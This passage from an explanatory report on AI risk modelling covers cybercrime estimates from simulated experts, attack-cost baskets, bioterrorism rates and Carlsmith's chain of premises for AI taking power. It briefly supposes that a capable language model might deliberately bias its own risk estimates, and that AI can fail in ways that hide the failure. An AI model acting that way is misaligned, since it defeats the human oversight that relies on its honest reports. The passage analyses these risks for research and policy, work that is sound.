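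Suppose experts put the chance of getting into a network at 62% if AI can solve the 16 easiest BountyBench tasks, and at 74% if it can solve the 31 easiest. A system that can solve the 21 easiest is a third of the way between them, so interpolation gives 66%. This assumes that the chance rises steadily, but the human experts expected it to stay flat, jump once AI could exploit the right kind of flaw, and then level off. Interpolating across such a jump would give estimates that are too high before it and too low after it. For their main results, Murray and colleagues rounded down to the nearest task that experts had considered.

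Real systems also don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. In the best BountyBench result available to Murray and colleagues, an OpenAI system found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. The experts' answers therefore apply to a hypothetical system whose abilities follow the difficulty ranking more closely than the real system's do.

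### SaferAI's estimates with and without AI

The table gives the main values for the small-firm scenario. The baseline comes from SaferAI's research, and the other two columns come from simulated experts. Each value is the most likely one.

| Factor | Baseline | Best AI of autumn 2025 | AI that can solve the hardest chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
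| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

No single change is large, but multiplying the most likely values of all the factors gives about 2.5 times the baseline harm with the AI of autumn 2025 and 5.7 times at the highest level. The Monte Carlo simulation gives lower totals because the ranges are skewed. Its most common result is $103 million with the AI of autumn 2025 and $196 million at the highest level.

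Of the seven scenarios in which autumn 2025 AI raised the estimated risk, phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional rise. The simulated experts thought AI would help with researching victims and writing personal messages. Otherwise, the scenarios showed no clear link between attackers' skill and how much AI helped them. The number of attempts was never the main reason the estimated risk changed, partly because the simulated experts expected groups to worry about attracting police attention.

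In the paired ransomware scenarios, the number of groups attacking small firms rose while the number attacking large firms barely changed, so there was no clear sign that AI lets attackers move to larger targets. For sabotage, the most capable AI attracted relatively more attackers to large facilities, but successful attacks grew less there than at small ones.

### How far to trust simulated experts

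Only the small-firm scenario has estimates from both human and simulated experts. For probabilities, the simulated answers were within 6% of the human ones on average and always within 15%. For quantities such as the number of groups or the cost of an attack, the simulated answers were up to 70% lower. The human panel also estimated a much larger rise in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

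The human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability that starts at 80% can rise by only a quarter before it reaches 100%, while the number of criminals has no such limit. The lack of a limit also means that quantities, the factors the experts agreed on least, can raise the total most.

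The human and simulated estimates are not quite comparable. For current AI, the human panel's Cybench estimates refer to a task that the fastest team solved in 11 minutes, while the simulated estimates refer to one that took 43 minutes. The human experts expected more harm from a system that was less capable on that test.

In two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a leading state, the estimated risk fell when attackers used the AI of autumn 2025. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. In the simulated experts' rationales, AI tools of that time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The simulated experts' ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which can lower an average even if the most likely value rises.

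For example, the PERT formula gave a mean of 13.5 groups for a range of 1 to 40 with a most likely value of 10. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 11 but gives a range of only 7 to 16, the mean is 11.2. The expert expects slightly more groups, yet the mean falls by 17%. If the means of three factors each fell by this much, their product would fall by 43%. A modeller can prevent this by asking for the change relative to the baseline and applying it to the whole baseline distribution.

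Some simulated answers also fell as AI became more capable. In the table, the chance of execution drops from 61% to 60%, even though an attacker could use the better system as if it were the weaker one. The human experts mostly avoided this inconsistency, perhaps because they saw all the tasks at once.

Jackson and colleagues raise the deeper objection that language models would be estimating the danger of systems much like themselves. The models may share those systems' blind spots, and a sufficiently capable one might bias its answers on purpose. Jackson and colleagues do not think this rules out simulated experts, since human experts are scarce and expensive, but they want human oversight and more tests against known outcomes. For now, the agreement on probabilities is a reason to use simulated experts for first estimates of attack steps, but human estimates are still needed for the numbers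 of attackers and attempts.

### How small gains multiply

Suppose AI adds ten percentage points to the chance of success at each of the five hardest steps in the small-firm scenario. The chance of completing all five rises by a factor of 2.08, from 10.9% to 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 22.7%. The other steps stay the same, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises by the same factor, from 6.4% to about 13%. If AI also multiplies the number of groups by 1.5, the attempts per group by 1.5 and the harm per successful attack by 1.2, expected yearly harm rises by a factor of 2.08 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.2 ≈ 5.6, from $102 million to about $570 million.

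A ten-percentage-point increase in a step's success rate helps attackers most at the steps where they fail most often. Raising the success rate of the execution step from 50% to 60% increases the overall success rate by a relative 20%, while raising that of the impact step from 80% to 90% increases it by only 12.5%.

The result also depends heavily on estimates that an expert could easily get slightly wrong. If AI adds 5 points to each step instead of 10, total harm rises by a factor of 3.9. If it adds 15, total harm rises by a factor of 7.8. No expert could reliably use a score on a hacking test to tell these three cases apart.

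### Whether recorded losses would show the rise

Even a 5.6-fold rise could be hard to see if it happened in only one scenario. The small-firm scenario produces about $21 million a year in ransoms. Multiplying that by 5.6 adds $97 million, or about 12% of the $820 million that Chainalysis traced worldwide in 2025. Chainalysis has revised past totals by similar or larger amounts, so a revision could hide the whole increase.

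If all ransomware grew 5.6-fold in a year, ransom payments would reach $4.6 billion, an increase nobody could overlook. A slower rise would be harder to attribute to AI. If the example's 4.7-fold growth in successful attacks were spread over three years, it would amount to 67% a year, less than the 77% growth in reported ransomware attacks in 2023.

SaferAI's calculation also assumes that every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. If only a fifth of the criminal activity changes, total harm rises to 1 + (0.2 × 4.6) ≈ 1.9 times the baseline. The same adjustment works for safeguards that stop some criminals from getting AI help. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the harm by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but only the added harm should be multiplied, because criminals without AI would still commit the baseline attacks.

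Flat losses would therefore be good evidence against a sudden, general surge in attacks, but weak evidence against a large increase in one kind of attack or a gradual increase across many kinds.

### Limits that the steps leave out

The figure of 5.6 also depends on the assumption that there are no constraints from outside the attack. The human experts on SaferAI's panel named several limits that better AI would not remove, and a modeller can roughly estimate their effects.

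Victims' ability to pay may limit the harm per attack. Ransomware groups already set their demands according to a firm's size, and a much larger demand may put the firm out of business. If the harm per attack cannot rise, the total increase falls from 5.6 times to 4.7 times.

Some experts thought the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate was getting accepted by a gang. LockBit, for example, asked for a one-bitcoin deposit. Newcomers could work alone with old ransomware, but victims might not take an unknown group's threats seriously. If police action and these barriers keep the number of groups at its old level, the increase falls further, to 3.1 times.

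If firms also improve their security enough to cut the chance of initial access from 70% to 50%, the increase is only 2.2 times.

Murray and colleagues left changes in defence out of their models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true of a firm with 100 employees, but it is about how soon each side adopts AI, so a forecast could reasonably hold defences fixed for the next six months but not for the next five years.

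Groups that seem new in one scenario may also have moved from another. Several experts pointed out that existing ransomware groups could turn to smaller firms or start stealing data as well as locking files. The number of groups in the small-firm scenario would rise, but total ransomware might not. Adding up the increases across scenarios would then overstate AI's effect on total crime.

### When AI reaches the top of the scale

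Scores on hacking tests have risen quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the full set of Cybench tasks, and by autumn 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks that Anthropic gave it. AI has advanced a lot since then, and Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2026 that more and more benchmarks were becoming too easy to distinguish between systems. SaferAI's figures for "current" AI are now out of date, and the highest level in the study is probably a better guide to what today's best systems can do.

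A system could reach the top of the scale on Cybench while failing a few harder tasks, because the hardest task that SaferAI chose ranks 38th of 42, counting from the easiest. On BountyBench, the hardest task that SaferAI chose is also the hardest of the 47 in its ranking.

The model gives the same estimates for every system that can solve the last task in the test, whether it only just solves that task or could also break into a well-defended company unaided. If the experts' other assumptions hold, those estimates are a minimum for the more capable system. Modellers then need harder tests, such as simulated company networks that an AI system has to attack from start to finish, and new expert estimates based on those tests.

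In 2025, the older estimates for the highest level were forecasts about hypothetical AI. If attackers now have such systems, a modeller can also test these estimates by checking whether the number of ransomware groups has risen from about 10 towards 18, and whether attempts per group have grown by about a quarter. The available loss data aren't enough for either check. The FBI's total for AI-related losses in 2025 mostly predates these systems, and neither it nor Chainalysis's total shows the number of groups or attempts.

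AI did 80–90% of the tactical work in one spying campaign, which is a reason to doubt the low estimates for attempts. Simulated experts expected the AI of autumn 2025 to raise attempts by only 8%. The campaign is only one example, and criminal groups differ from state spying agencies. But if AI can do most of the labour in an attack, an 8% increase is plausible only if something other than labour limits attackers.

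### Estimating costs instead of probabilities

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes estimating how much AI reduces the cost of an attack. It compares this to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods, and proposes tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks. The researchers chose the basket by drawing on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

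To find out which phases of an attack cost the most, the researchers asked ten security experts at Google about 13 very damaging attacks since 2010. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money each phase would take a typical Google specialist without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

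| Phase | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing tools | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Carrying out the final aim | 18% | 5 |
| Exploiting a weakness | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

These shares help estimate the number of attempts, which cannot be estimated from SaferAI's chain of steps. If AI halves the cost of preparing tools, the whole attack becomes 18% cheaper, and a group with a fixed budget can afford about 1.2 times as many attempts. Even if preparing tools became free, the group could afford only 1.6 times as many, because the other phases would still cost the same.

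The two methods can also disagree about which phase matters. SaferAI gives reconnaissance a 100% chance of success, so it never stops an attack, but it accounts for about a fifth of the cost in the Google estimates. These results are compatible because a phase that is certain to succeed can still take much of an attacker's time, and a low-cost phase can often fail. Murray and colleagues consider likelihood the more widely applicable measure because it also suits risks other than cybercrime. For cybercrime, a modeller can use costs to estimate the number of attempts and probabilities to estimate the chance that each succeeds.

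The Google figures are only a rough guide to ordinary crime, because the researchers chose the attacks for their exceptional damage and a criminal's costs are unlikely to resemble a Google specialist's. The researchers also tested an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges, but that result is long out of date. The cost shares may stay accurate for longer because they describe attacks without AI, but they will change as defences change.

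### Thresholds that update with evidence

The thresholds in developers' safety policies often use words such as "meaningful" or "significant", which readers could interpret differently. A few are numerical. The AI company Magic, for example, set one at a tenfold cut in the cost of breaking critical infrastructure. Given the average cost shares in the table, AI would have to make the five most expensive phases free to cut costs that much, so a system could make attacks far cheaper without coming near the threshold.

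*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes stating thresholds as probabilities and calculating those probabilities with a Bayesian network. A regulator might decide that the chance of expected yearly harm above $2 billion should be no more than 5%. In SaferAI's simulation of the small-firm scenario, the 95th percentile is $1.7 billion for the AI of autumn 2025 and $2.9 billion for the highest level. Only the AI of autumn 2025 would meet the threshold, although the most common result for both is below $200 million. The decision therefore depends on the upper end of the experts' ranges, which they know least about.

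A network can also combine experts' estimates with new data. The modeller treats an expert's opinion as if it came from a certain number of observed cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of a step at 10%, and the modeller gives this the weight of 20 attempts, two of them successful. If investigators then record 15 successes in 50 real attempts, the new estimate is (2 + 15) ÷ (20 + 50), or about 24%. Had the opinion been given the weight of 200 attempts, the new estimate would be only 14%. An overconfident expert can therefore keep the estimate too close to an outdated value, which is a particular danger when AI is changing the factor.

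SaferAI builds each of its networks around a single kind of attack. The threshold approach starts from a decision, such as whether a developer should release a system, and includes any variables that affect it, such as defences. Standard networks cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly show higher profits attracting more criminals, whose attacks then lead firms to spend more on security. A modeller can get round this by making a copy of the network for each year and linking the copies, so that this year's profits affect next year's number of criminal groups and this year's losses affect next year's defences. Each link needs its own estimate, and there are hardly any data on how quickly criminals or firms react.

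## Estimating risks that have no record

No terrorist has caused an epidemic, and no AI system has permanently escaped human control, so modellers of these risks have no total to divide and no recorded harm to compare with their predictions. Top-down reasoning can still set an upper limit on some of these risks, because a long run of years without an event is evidence that the event is unlikely in any given year.

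### What an empty record rules out

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, cites a count of nine deaths from bioterrorism between 1970 and 2019, none of them in an epidemic. Suppose terrorist epidemics had a constant yearly rate, λ, over those 50 years. The chance of seeing none is e^(−50λ). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

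e^(−50λ) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 ÷ 50 = 6% a year

Dividing three by the number of years without an event gives an approximate upper bound on the event's annual rate. After 50 years without an event, the bound is about 0.06 per year, because at any higher rate there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no events in that time.

The 6% is a ceiling and would be a poor best estimate. To get a best estimate, a modeller can use Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years: (0 + 1) ÷ (50 + 2) = 1.9%. The rule assumes that, before anyone looked at the record, every yearly probability from 0% to 100% was equally likely, which few people would believe about a terrorist epidemic. Under another common starting assumption, the modeller adds a half to the number of events and one to the number of years, which gives 0.5 ÷ 51, or about 1%. The two estimates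 use the same record and differ only because of the starting assumption.

As with the early reactor record, 50 years without an event are too few to show that it is very rare. Even if the true rate were 1% a year, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no events in that time. Righetti estimates that one type of attack, without further help from AI, has a 0.15% chance of happening each year. Ruling out a rate that high would take 2,000 years without an attack.

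Most AI risk models lack even an upper limit on their estimates. Murray and colleagues write that data for checking these models is generally scarce, but they name biological weapons as an exception because the lack of recent attacks limits how high an estimate can be.

### When AI changes the rate

The 6% bound assumes a constant rate. If AI raised the rate only in the last two of the 50 years, then only those two years are evidence about the current rate. They give an upper bound of 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 epidemics a year, which is too high to be useful.

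To make use of the other 48 years, the modeller has to assume how much AI raised the rate. If it made epidemics k times as frequent, two years with AI count as 2k years without it, and the upper bound on the current rate is:

3k ÷ (48 + 2k)

With no change (k = 1), this gives the original 6%. With a sevenfold rise, roughly Righetti's estimate for one future level of AI, it gives 34%. Because k has to come from experts or a bottom-up model, the bound is no longer independent of them.

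The rate can also change for reasons other than AI. Righetti points out that terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. Few terrorists may have had this aim during the fifty quiet years, so the rate from those years may be a poor estimate for a period when more of them do.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a modeller takes a base rate. If one class contains no events, a different one may contain some. For example, Righetti lists a 1977 influenza outbreak as a possible accidental release. It wasn't terrorism, but it might count as an epidemic that people caused. Counting it as one event in 50 years gives a rate of 2% a year, with an upper bound of 9.5%.

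The same problem affects the factors inside a model. Righetti needed the chance that someone who could make a virus in a laboratory would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it. Nobody has data on this, so he looked at other difficult crimes:

- Two of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured their target (6%).
- Ten of 48 recorded attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon succeeded (21%).
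- About a quarter of terrorist attacks in Europe killed anyone.
- Eighteen of 23 sophisticated robberies succeeded (78%).

The highest figure is 13 times the lowest. Righetti treats the plots as a lower bound because presidents are so well guarded, and the robberies as an upper bound because the list probably favours successes. He settles on 26% for people without a biology PhD. He also mentions raising the figure to 50%, which would nearly double this group's contribution.

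An estimated rate depends on the denominator as much as on the number of events. To estimate how many people would attempt such an attack, Righetti assumes that attempts are about as common as plots against US presidents, and divides 32 plots by 400 million person-years (one person living for one year). That gives roughly 0.1 per million people per year. But the US population has accumulated about 19 billion person-years since 1945, which would give about 0.002. The smaller denominator may cover only science graduates, in which case the numerator should include only plots by science graduates.

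Righetti's other comparison gives 0.01 per million. He found about two past attackers in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they had been able to make one. Some plots never become public, so that count could be too low. He reports that some specialists think the true number of Americans who intend to use the poison ricin is more than 30 times the official figure.

### Righetti's model of bioterrorism

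Righetti models attacks by "lone wolves", meaning one to five people whom no state or terrorist organisation directs. An epidemic in the model is an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model has six factors:

expected yearly deaths = people × laboratory success × operational success × willingness × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

He estimates the first four separately for three groups, then recalculates for a future AI system that passes two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a known virus. In the second, judges rate attack plans made with AI's help as satisfactory. The table gives his values without and with such a system, before any safeguards. The last row is the product of the others.

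| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Willing to try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Releases per 1,000 years | 6.0 → 12.1 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 0.5 → 10.4 |

Righetti's summary tables label operational success as the share of people who would be caught, but his calculation uses it as a success rate. He leaves the rate unchanged because he expects AI's help with planning to be offset by the less capable people it would bring to this stage.

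The last row adds up to 8.1 releases per 1,000 years without the AI system and 56.8 with it. Righetti gives each release a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, so the yearly risk rises from 0.16% to 1.1%. The medians from his Monte Carlo simulation are almost the same, at 0.15% and 1.05%, with 90% ranges of 0.02–1.4% and 0.15–12.75%.

The AI system also changes the main source of risk. Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the releases without it but about a fifth with it, because science graduates outnumber them by more than 100 to 1.

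The trial would measure only part of this rise. If laboratory success among science graduates rises from 1% to 11% and nothing else changes, the yearly risk reaches 0.47%. The rest of the increase depends on Righetti's judgements that AI would also help the other two groups and that more people would try once success became more likely. He considers this link between ability and willingness important and hard to measure.

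Even the 11% may be too high, because the trial lasts three months and Righetti estimates that only 32% of attackers who work for one month would continue for three. If the extra 10 percentage points apply only to those who continue, laboratory success rises to about 4%, and the yearly risk with AI is 0.7% instead of 1.1%. A trial that accounted for people giving up would avoid this problem.

Righetti estimates deaths from the record of natural epidemics, which is much better than the record of attacks. He assumes about 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $8.75 million each, or roughly $100 billion a year. He estimates 52,000 deaths a year if AI also helped people find more dangerous viruses.

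These totals are medians, so they understate expected harm. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, his published ranges imply means of about 8,000 deaths a year without the AI system and 58,000 with it.

### Asking for the overall risk

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) reviewed Righetti's model. They entered their own values for each factor, saw the result, and could then give a different overall estimate. Their medians, a yearly risk of 0.1% rising to 0.6%, were close to his. But they had read a draft of his reasoning first, which may have pulled their answers towards his.

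Individual reviewers disagreed widely, and some of their 90% ranges did not overlap. Uncertainty also grew along the chain. The group's typical range covered a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the yearly risk and 1,000 for deaths.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger study in 2025, with 46 experts and 22 superforecasters who had not seen Righetti's estimates. The institute asked them directly for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. When asked to assume that AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, they gave a median of 1.5%. When they also assumed strong safeguards on AI and on the supply of genetic material, the median fell to 0.4%.

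The fivefold rise in the direct estimates and the sevenfold rise in Righetti's model are similar in size but measure different things. The institute's question covers anyone who might cause an epidemic, including states and organised groups. Its higher death threshold makes little difference, because about 95% of the epidemics in Righetti's model kill more than 100,000 people. The two studies also assume different AI abilities.

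The estimates are also not independent, because the same experts and superforecasters answered questions about Righetti's factors, and he used some of their answers. Their answers on laboratory success differed by several orders of magnitude. Respondents split into two camps on whether any known virus would be suitable for such an attack, so few of them held a view close to the median.

Some survey answers conflict with the absence of any such epidemic on record. Forecasts of willingness among biology PhDs ranged from about 1 to 100 per million per year, compared with Righetti's 0.3. Combined with his other baseline values, a willingness of 100 per million would produce an epidemic every two or three years, or about 20 in half a century. The upper bound of 6% a year on the chance of an epidemic limits willingness to about 15 per million. Righetti suspects that some people misunderstood the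 question, and he gives the survey less weight than his reference classes for this estimate. A modeller can check any chain of estimates against the record in this way, even when the event has never happened.

### AI-enabled computer worms

There are many records of cybercrime, but few concern its worst events. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) study data-damaging worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves and encrypt or destroy files. The two main precedents are WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion.

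Near misses add to this sparse record. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers meant it to stay mostly within Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion.

The precedents also help show which factor matters most. Both attacks used powerful tools that the US National Security Agency had developed, and both came within two months after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked those tools in April 2017. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main obstacle for attackers is making such tools, which they call elite exploits.

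They then estimated the risk in two ways, using a survey in which 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters answered each round. Respondents had to assume that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to make an elite exploit within three months, and that anyone could download the AI without safeguards.

| Method | What it estimates | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model of capability, willingness and damage | Yearly expected damage from the first major worm | Up by about $1–10 billion |
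| Direct question | Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more in 2026 | Roughly tripled |
| Direct question | Total expected damage from all such worms in 2026 | Up two to five times, to tens of billions of dollars |

The model leaves out every worm after the first, so its figure should be lower than the direct estimate of total damage. The two estimates can agree on the order of magnitude without matching exactly.

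The direct estimates are high compared with the record. WannaCry and NotPetya cost about $0.4 billion a year when averaged over 1998 to 2023, the period of the study's list of major worms. If AI multiplied total damage by at most five and brought it to at least $10 billion a year, the respondents' baseline was at least $2 billion a year. Including earlier worms would raise the recorded average somewhat. The respondents may also have allowed for a disaster that hasn't happened yet. A $100 billion worm once in 26 years would add almost $4 billion a year.

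The median expert predicted that AI would reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster predicted 2029. After Halstead and Righetti finished the survey in January 2026, Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was far better at making exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti now call both dates conservative. A risk estimate that includes a guess about the date has to be redone after such a surprise, but one that simply assumes AI has reached a given level is still useful.

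### Carlsmith's six premises

Loss of control over AI has never happened, or nearly happened, on the scale that worries people most. The best-known attempt to estimate its probability is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2021. He estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems that plan and act on their own would permanently take power from humanity. He gave each premise in his argument a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

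| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
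| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%. In 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities are enough to produce that difference. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives 12%, and subtracting ten gives 1.8%. No evidence available in 2021 could have settled any of these probabilities to within ten points. AI has advanced so much since then that the probability for the first premise now looks too low. Raising only that one to 95% gives 7.5%.

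### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that long chains like this one make almost anything look unlikely, a mistake he calls the multiple stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gives a less than 2% chance of winning the nomination, but Trump won it.

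Yudkowsky blames the way people choose the probabilities. They tend to judge each stage as if a candidate who had survived the earlier ones were no stronger than at the start. They are also reluctant to give any stage a probability of 95% or 99%. The event may also happen without one of the stages. In Carlsmith's chain, for example, a developer might build a dangerous system even if the incentives were weak. The chain gives that route a probability of zero, just as a model without a leak term gives zero probability to causes it doesn't list.

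Nate Soares, of the same institute, made this objection in his review of Carlsmith's report and put the risk at more than three in four. He has also argued that the chain should consist of the many things humanity has to get right to avoid a catastrophe, instead of the things that have to go wrong to cause one. Given six events that each have an 80% chance, the risk is 26% if a catastrophe requires all of them and 74% if safety requires all of them. A forecaster who finds both kinds of list plausible does not yet have a reliable estimate.

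One reply is that if each probability is estimated correctly, given that the earlier steps have happened, the product is right however long the chain, so a critic should say which probabilities are too low. Silver's case is also only one example, and a 2% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens.

The bias can also go the other way. People often find a detailed story more convincing than they should, and someone absorbed in a scenario may overestimate the probability of every step. If six steps each have a 50% probability but are estimated at 60%, the total will be about three times too high. The experiments on splitting estimates did not test such chains. A forecaster can at least estimate the total directly before building the chain, and then work out which steps explain any difference between the two results.

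SaferAI is extending its numerical method to biological and similar threats but taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control. One difficulty is that loss of control has no baseline. Murray and colleagues note that it cannot happen in a world without AI, whereas a criminal can attack with or without AI.

It is also hard to list the ways a harm with no precedent could happen. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear engineers can mostly specify in advance how a reactor might fail, whereas general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the failure. They describe a compromise from Wisakanto and colleagues in which assessors trace possible paths to harm and place each risk in a broad probability band instead of giving it an exact probability. Even if each band spans a factor of ten, assessors can still distinguish a one-in-100 risk from a one-in-10,000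 risk.

### Why a sum of scenarios is closer to a lower bound

If every scenario's estimate is right and no event is counted twice, the estimates add up to no more than the total risk. The sum will usually be lower, because nobody can model every scenario. Righetti suggests treating his estimates as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI, since they leave out states, larger groups and other weapons. Murray and colleagues say they gave up breadth to describe each scenario in enough detail to estimate it. Touzet and colleagues criticize published scenarios in general, including both GovAI studies, because each tends to cover a single kind of risk.

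The sum is not a strict lower bound on the risk, because an overestimate in one scenario can be larger than all the risk the list leaves out. Righetti's range for the baseline starts at 0.02% a year, well below his median of 0.15%.

Top-down and bottom-up estimates together give a range for the annual risk of a terrorist epidemic before AI. The bottom-up model gives a rough floor of 0.15%, and 50 years without such an epidemic give a ceiling of 6%, which is 40 times higher. The true rate could lie anywhere in between. With the AI system in Righetti's scenario, the floor rises to about 1%, and the ceiling depends on how much AI has changed the rate.

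A lower bound on risk can still help a government choose between safeguards. Suppose one safeguard keeps the AI system from helping anyone without a biology PhD, and another halves the chance of operational success for everyone. In Righetti's model, the first cuts the yearly risk from 1.1% to 0.28%, and the second cuts it to 0.57%. If willingness in all three groups is ten times lower than he thinks, both results fall by a factor of ten and the first safeguard is still better.

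The ranking is less secure if the error affects only one group. The second safeguard becomes the better choice if more than about one biology PhD in a million would try each year. The estimate used here is 0.3 per million, but Righetti's range goes up to 3. Including organised groups, which are outside the model, could also change the order. They may already employ people with PhDs, so the first safeguard would do little against them, while the second might stop some of their attacks.

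Certifying that a system is safe is harder, because it requires an upper limit on the total risk from all routes. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's limit of less than one per billion flight hours for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely. An airline fleet would need three billion flight hours without such a failure to demonstrate this from its record alone, using the rule of dividing three by the time without an event. Touzet and colleagues found that aviation and the four other industries they studied therefore require firm guarantees against the worst failures in addition to using probabilities. AI developers cannot yet give such guarantees because they do not understand the inner workings of their systems well enough.
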